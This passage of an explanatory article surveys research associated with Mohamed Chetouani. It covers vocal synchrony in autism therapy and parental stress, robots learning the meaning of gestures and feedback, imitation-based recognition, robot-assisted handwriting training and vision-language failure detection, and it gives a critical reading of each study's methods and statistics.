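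Synchrony in the first session had no reliable link with progress. At three months, children made faster progress if determinism was high relative to recurrence, with a correlation of 0.48 for loudness (95% credible interval 0.16 to 0.72). After a year, most of the links involved laminarity relative to determinism, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.44. Bertamini and his co-authors suggested that therapy may benefit from predictable exchanges early on and smoother, more flexible ones later.

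The three-month result is more useful because the last session took place just before the final assessment, too late to predict much. But the researchers examined about 250 correlations in 25 children, and some would look convincing by chance. They kept only results that held up in at least four of eight versions of the analysis. This makes the results less likely to depend on one choice of settings, but it doesn't rule out chance correlations, because every version used the same children.

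A simpler explanation may also be that some children vocalised more than others. The analysis treated silence as a state of the voice, so it could count moments when both people were silent as matches. A child who vocalised more would share less silence with the therapist, which could lower recurrence and raise the ratio of determinism to recurrence. Such a child might also develop faster for other reasons. The study did not control for children's initial abilities or for differences between therapists, and Bertamini and colleagues described it as exploratory. A test on new patients would have to show that synchrony predicts progress better than initial language level does.

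### Parental stress

Logrieco, Bertamini and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Stress and Caregiver Role Modulate Child–Caregiver Prosodic Synchrony in Autism*, applied a similar method to parents at the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome. They recruited 31 autistic children and had complete data for 26. Each child played with each parent for five minutes, one and two years after starting treatment, and the parents completed a stress questionnaire.

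Of 32 statistical models, two passed every stage of selection. In one, vocal exchanges between parent and child were about 0.2 standard deviations less stable when the parent's stress was one standard deviation higher. In the other, the exchanges were less structured by a similar amount. The researchers also disrupted the timing between the two voices 100 times while preserving each speaker's vocal characteristics. The links with stress disappeared, which suggests they depended on moment-to-moment timing.

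The average p-values of the two models, 0.010 and 0.027, were above the threshold of 0.002 that the researchers had calculated for 32 tests. They relied instead on a simulation, in which a false positive had about a 0.0003 chance of passing the whole selection. They also reported that stress had stronger effects in fathers. This finding rests on separate correlations, because the models did not test whether the effect differed between mothers and fathers.

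The comparison between mothers and fathers depends heavily on the choice of measure. For one acoustic feature, Logrieco and colleagues concluded that exchanges with fathers were less structured, because the ratio of determinism to recurrence was lower (1.73 against 1.84 for mothers at the first session). But determinism itself was higher with fathers (0.79 against 0.74), and the ratio was lower only because recurrence was higher too.

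A higher score is also not necessarily better, because too much synchrony can mean that a parent is intrusive or that the exchange has become rigid. Too little can mean that the partners are disengaged. In the Rome study, children with lower developmental scores had more predictable exchanges with their fathers on one measure. The study cannot establish whether stress disrupts interaction or difficult interaction causes stress, and nobody has yet tested its findings on a new group of families.

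### LiLLab

Chetouani coordinates LiLLab, a living lab for neurodevelopment. Living labs involve the future users of a technology in designing and testing it, usually where they would use it. For neurodevelopment, these users include autistic people, their families, clinicians and teachers. This gives them a larger role than they had in the studies above, where families mainly provided recordings for researchers to analyse.

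## Robots that learn from people

The programs in the autism studies analysed recorded interactions. A robot that learns from a person has to interpret that person's behaviour as it happens, and its own actions affect what the person does next. Chetouani and his colleagues have studied both robots that learn from people and children who learn by teaching a robot.

In interactive robot learning, a person teaches the robot as it learns. A teaching signal is anything the teacher does that the robot can learn from. Teachers can demonstrate a task by performing it. They can also give an instruction, such as pointing left to make the robot turn left, or evaluative feedback, such as nodding when the robot has done the right thing.

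Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives numerical rewards according to a rule a programmer wrote. The robot uses these rewards to estimate which actions bring the most reward in the long run, and gradually chooses those actions more often.

A robot learning by trial and error without help can need millions of attempts, and it may damage itself or hurt someone if it explores at random. A teacher can speed up learning, but human signals are harder to use than a programmed reward. People don't comment on every action. A nod may mean approval of the last action or encouragement for the next one, so a robot can't just treat it as a reward. Teachers also make mistakes and use different gestures. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) surveys the forms such advice can take and the methods for interpreting it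 when nobody has defined its meaning beforehand.

### Recognising people through imitation

Babies and adults often copy each other's movements. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff has argued that babies use this imitation to check whether someone is a person they have met before, since they can't yet ask for a name. Boucenna, Cohen, Meltzoff and colleagues explored this idea with robots in *Robots Learn to Recognize Individuals from Imitative Encounters with People and Avatars* (2016).

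In the first experiment, a small humanoid robot called Nao took up one of five postures at random, and a person copied it. This let the robot match what it saw with the position of its own body, so nobody had to label the images. Learning took less than two minutes. The roles then reversed, and the robot copied the person.

The robot's software selected small patches of the camera image, mostly around corners and the ends of lines. It compared each patch with stored examples and added an artificial neuron when none was similar enough. In an earlier experiment described in Chetouani's Toulouse slides, the robot needed more neurons to learn from autistic children than from typically developing children or adults. The autistic children's postures varied more, which probably explains the difference. The number of neurons also jumped whenever the robot changed partners. The 2016 system added a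 detector that tracked the robot's prediction error. A sudden rise in the error signalled a new partner, and the system then assigned a neuron to that person.

To test recognition, the researchers showed the system 100 images of each partner under each of four conditions. Some were images it had learned from, and others were frames it had skipped or that came later in the session. The images appeared either in their original order or shuffled. The table gives the percentage of images for which the system picked the right partner.

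| Experiment | Chance | Seen, in order | Seen, shuffled | Unseen, in order | Unseen, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nao, 41 people, postures | 2.4 | 81.1 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| Robot head, 25 adults, facial expressions | 4 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 86.0 | 77.9 |
| Nao, 12 avatars, postures | 8.3 | 93.1 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 84.7 |

The 41 people were 15 autistic children, 15 typically developing children and 11 adults. All the scores are far above chance, but they are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Each person took part only once, so even the unseen images came from the same few minutes, with the same clothes and background. The experiments therefore didn't test recognition on another day, which is what matters in Meltzoff's theory. The published margins of error, about 1.5 points in the first experiment, also seem to have been calculated as if the 4,100 images were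 independent, although they came from only 41 people.

Boucenna and colleagues recognised that the robot might be relying on something like the colour of a T-shirt, so they checked using the avatars. These were all white and differed only in features such as arm length and head size, yet the robot still told them apart. This rules out clothing as the sole explanation, but the robot may have recognised body shape rather than a way of moving. They also didn't compare the robot with one that watched people without any imitation, so the study doesn't show that imitation was necessary.

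### Learning what a gesture means

Robots that follow gestures usually need a programmer to specify in advance what each gesture means. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019) removed this requirement in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*. Their robot detects the teacher's gesture and treats it as an instruction, but has to learn which action it refers to while learning the task. Anis Najar completed a doctorate on this subject at UPMC in 2017. Olivier Sigaud, who works on machine learning at ISIR, is one of Chetouani's regular co-authors.

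The method relies on the fact that the same action is often right in many situations, or "states". If the teacher points left in ten different states, the robot can combine what it learns in all ten to interpret the gesture, then use the gesture in an eleventh. Each step of learning goes as follows:

1. The robot observes its current state $s$. If the teacher makes a gesture, the robot adds one to its count for that gesture in that state. It treats the most frequent gesture $i$ as the instruction for $s$, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it and an occasional error does little harm.
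2. The robot consults two sets of preferences, one for actions in state $s$ and one for actions after gesture $i$. It converts each set into probabilities and calculates its confidence, which is the gap between the two most probable actions. It follows whichever set gives the higher confidence.
3. It performs an action $a$, and the teacher gives feedback $f$, which is 1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong".
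4. It updates both sets of preferences by the same amount, where $\beta$ is the learning rate:

$$p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \beta f, \qquad p(i,a) \leftarrow p(i,a) + \beta f$$

Suppose there are eight possible actions, all preferences start at zero and $\beta$ is 0.1. The teacher points left in five different states, and each time the robot happens to move left and gets a nod. Its preference for moving left is now 0.1 in each of those states and 0.5 in response to the gesture. In a new sixth state, the state alone gives the robot a confidence of 0. If the teacher points left there, the gesture gives it a confidence of about 0.08, so it moves left.

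The robot can also learn from a programmed reward. The temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, then replaces $f$. Here $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the robot's estimate of the future reward from a state, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A positive error means the action turned out better than expected.

Najar and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated teacher who never made mistakes. They ran 1,000 training sessions on each of two tasks and reported the largest number of teaching signals that any session needed. For sorting objects, the maximum fell from 563 with feedback alone to 159 with feedback and gestures together, a 72% reduction. For navigating a maze, it fell from 568 to 227, a 60% reduction.

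The method worked well when instructions were missing but less well when they were wrong. When 30% of instructions were wrong, the robot still learned faster in the maze and in most sorting sessions, though the slowest sorting sessions took longer than with feedback alone. When half were wrong, the gestures did more harm than good on both tasks. The robot could also misread gestures in the maze when it learned from a programmed reward and received few instructions. Some positions had two equally good moves, so the robot could settle on one while the teacher signalled the other. Adding human feedback solved this because the teacher could correct the robot.

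The researchers then taught a real two-armed Baxter robot to put plain objects on one side of a table and patterned ones on the other. A camera detected the teacher's nods, head shakes and hand gestures. The small version of the task had 72 states. The large one had 864 because the robot also recorded each object's colour and size, which were irrelevant to the sorting. The table gives averages over four sessions in each condition.

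| | Small task, feedback only | Small task, with gestures | Large task, feedback only | Large task, with gestures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training time (minutes) | 33 | 25 | 67 | 31 |
| Feedback signals | 235 | 135 | 466 | 165 |
| Instructions | 0 | 29 | 0 | 50 |
| Steps in undesired states | 29 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The total number of teaching signals fell by 30% on the small task and by more than half on the large one. The robot also spent less time in undesired states, such as holding an object in the wrong hand. The larger saving on the large task makes sense because gestures greatly reduce what the robot has to learn. With 864 states and nine actions, a robot without gestures has up to 7,776 preferences to learn (864 × 9). With nine gestures, it has to learn 81 preferences (9 × 9) and link each state to a gesture, for a total of 945 items.

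The main weakness of the Baxter experiment is that the only teacher was Najar, who knew exactly how the system worked. He gave feedback at every step and used one gesture per action. A screen on the robot's head also showed him which gesture the robot had linked to the current state, so he gave an instruction only when one was missing or wrong. Ordinary users would probably be less consistent. The researchers also compared the method with only one alternative, feedback alone. A comparison with gestures that a programmer had labelled in advance would show how much extra teaching the robot needs to work out their meaning itself.

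### Children who teach a robot to write

About a third of children between 4 and 12 have some difficulty with handwriting, according to *The iReCheck project* (Tozadore, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians call severe cases dysgraphia. Children with dysgraphia often avoid writing, so they get less practice and fall further behind. Chetouani, David Cohen, Salvatore Anzalone and colleagues in Lausanne have tried to break this cycle by asking the child to teach a robot whose handwriting is worse than the child's.

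*It Is Not the Robot Who Learns, It Is Me* (Gargot, Asselborn and colleagues, 2021) describes a boy, R, with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, severe dyslexia and a coordination disorder. After a year of weekly occupational therapy, he still refused to use a pencil in class, and his writing was too poor to score on the BHK, a standard test in which children copy a text for five minutes. His therapist then introduced a Nao robot. Nao pretended to write a word badly on a tablet, R corrected it, and the robot's writing gradually improved. R also played tablet games that trained pen pressure, tilt and speed.

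R had 20 sessions over 30 weeks, about 500 minutes in total. His writing became better and faster on the BHK, which two experts scored without knowing the order of the tests. He stopped avoiding writing and was ready to return to a regular school with special support. He also sat up straighter, and the average distance between his nose and writing hand grew from 21 cm to nearly 30 cm. He soon saw through the scenario, and his remark about who was really learning gave the paper its title.

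Earlier therapy had failed, which makes it less likely that R would have improved anyway, but a single case can't rule that out. It also can't separate the robot's effect from that of the games or the therapist, who was present throughout. Gargot and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

The next study was larger but did not use the same randomisation. In *Robot-assisted handwriting training* (2025), Zou, Gauthier and colleagues worked with 18 children at a day-care centre, all with dysgraphia and other developmental disorders. Each child had nine weekly sessions of about 20 minutes with QTrobot, a humanoid with a screen for a face. A therapist or teacher controlled the robot from a tablet, choosing from 120 ready-made behaviours. Two children dropped out, and 15 had usable BHK scores from before and after the training.

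Zou and colleagues reported that 11 of the 15 children (73.3%) improved by at least one standard deviation in quality or speed, including two who improved in one but got worse in the other. The group as a whole showed no significant change in quality (p = 0.62), speed (p = 0.49) or self-esteem. The 73.3% is a poor guide to whether the training worked, because a rise in either score was enough and scores naturally vary from one test to the next. The study had no control group to show how many children improve this much without a robot.

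The results don't show that the method fails, either. The children had less than half as much training as R, and reviews of handwriting therapy recommend at least 20 sessions, twice a week. They also took the final test right after a practice session, when they may have been tired.

In the study by Zou and colleagues, children's writing improved more when there was less talking in a session (coefficient −0.5, p = 0.018). They nevertheless cited the link between speech and improvement as evidence that social interaction supports progress. The amount of speech was one of nine such measures, so the result could also be due to chance.

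The design was a stronger test of whether it matters who controls the robot. Eleven children each had one session, at a randomly chosen point, in which the robot ran by itself on a fixed script. It acted more often than when a caregiver controlled it, yet people talked less and the children looked at the tablet less. Some children became upset when it kept asking them to play a game they were losing. However, the scripted robot also chose the games, so the difference may come from the choice of game rather than the robot's social behaviour.

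### Robots that detect their own mistakes

Chetouani also co-authored a broad statement on the field with Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025). *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* lists three advantages of involving people while a robot learns: the robot needs less experience, its behaviour comes closer to what people want, and it explores more safely. The Baxter experiment supports the first and third, at least with an expert teacher.

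A teacher can't watch a robot all day, so some of Chetouani's recent work has looked at whether the robot can judge its own performance. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, to detect failures. Earlier detectors mostly looked for control errors, such as dropping an object. *I-FailSense* concentrated on cases in which the robot skilfully performs the wrong action, such as turning a pink block right when told to turn it left.

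The training examples came from existing recordings of successful tasks, with about 150 demonstrations of each of 34 simulated tasks. Half the examples kept their original instruction, and the rest received a different instruction of the same type, so a recording of a robot lifting a red block might be labelled "lift the blue block". This produces many examples of failure without anyone having to make a robot fail.

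The researchers first trained the model to answer "success" or "fail" given a series of images and an instruction. They then froze it and attached three small classifiers to different layers of the network. The final decision is a vote in which each classifier's answer counts once and the model's own answer counts twice.

I-FailSense was right 90% of the time on simulated examples of this kind, where guessing would give 50%. It had not trained on a different set of simulated tasks, which consisted mostly of control errors, but it still beat a model trained specifically for those tasks by 19 percentage points. On recordings of real robots, it reached 74% after a little extra training.

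That last figure is too low for a robot to rely on. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and the detector is 74% accurate on both successes and failures. It would catch about 7 of the 10 failures but also raise about 23 false alarms, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. Other groups are working on the same problem with more varied data. *Guardian* (2025) describes a detector trained on more than 36,000 examples, including errors in both planning and execution. The detector improved a robot system that uses a language model to plan.

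Hamed Rahimi, a co-lead author on I-FailSense, also works with Chetouani on adapting robots to their users. ISIR lists two of their papers from the 2025 ICMI conference. *USER-VLM 360* is about tuning vision-language models so that a social robot's responses suit the person in front of it, and the other is about modelling users' demographic characteristics. Such adaptation is risky because a robot that guesses someone's age or background from their appearance may be wrong, and may stereotype them even when it is right.

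### Training networks, books and the question of autonomy

ANIMATAS, the doctoral network that Chetouani coordinated, ran until 2022 as part of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme. It aimed to give robots and virtual characters better social abilities for use in schools. Uppsala University, where Ginevra Castellano works, was a partner.

His research with Castellano on legible motion, like the Baxter experiment, deals with teachers' need to know what a robot has understood and what it is about to do. Baxter showed this on a screen, while a legible robot shows it through its movements. In *SLOT-V*, their 2022 paper with Sebastian Wallkötter, the robot plans its movements using a model of the observer that it has learned from examples.

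Chetouani has co-edited two books on how people and AI systems work together. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023), edited with Virginia Dignum, Paul Lukowicz and Carles Sierra, grew out of an advanced course and includes his overview of interactive robot learning. He edited *Handbook of Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) with Andrzej Nowak and Lukowicz.

He also wrote *Ethical Perspectives on Natural Autonomy and Artificial Autonomy* with Meriem Beghili and the philosopher Anouk Barberousse. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 Robophilosophy conference in Aarhus. Engineers usually call a robot autonomous if it works without a person controlling it, while philosophers often use the word for a person's capacity to govern their own life. A robot can be autonomous in the engineers' sense and still be rigid, like the scripted robot in the handwriting study, which kept proposing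 the same game to children even when they were losing.
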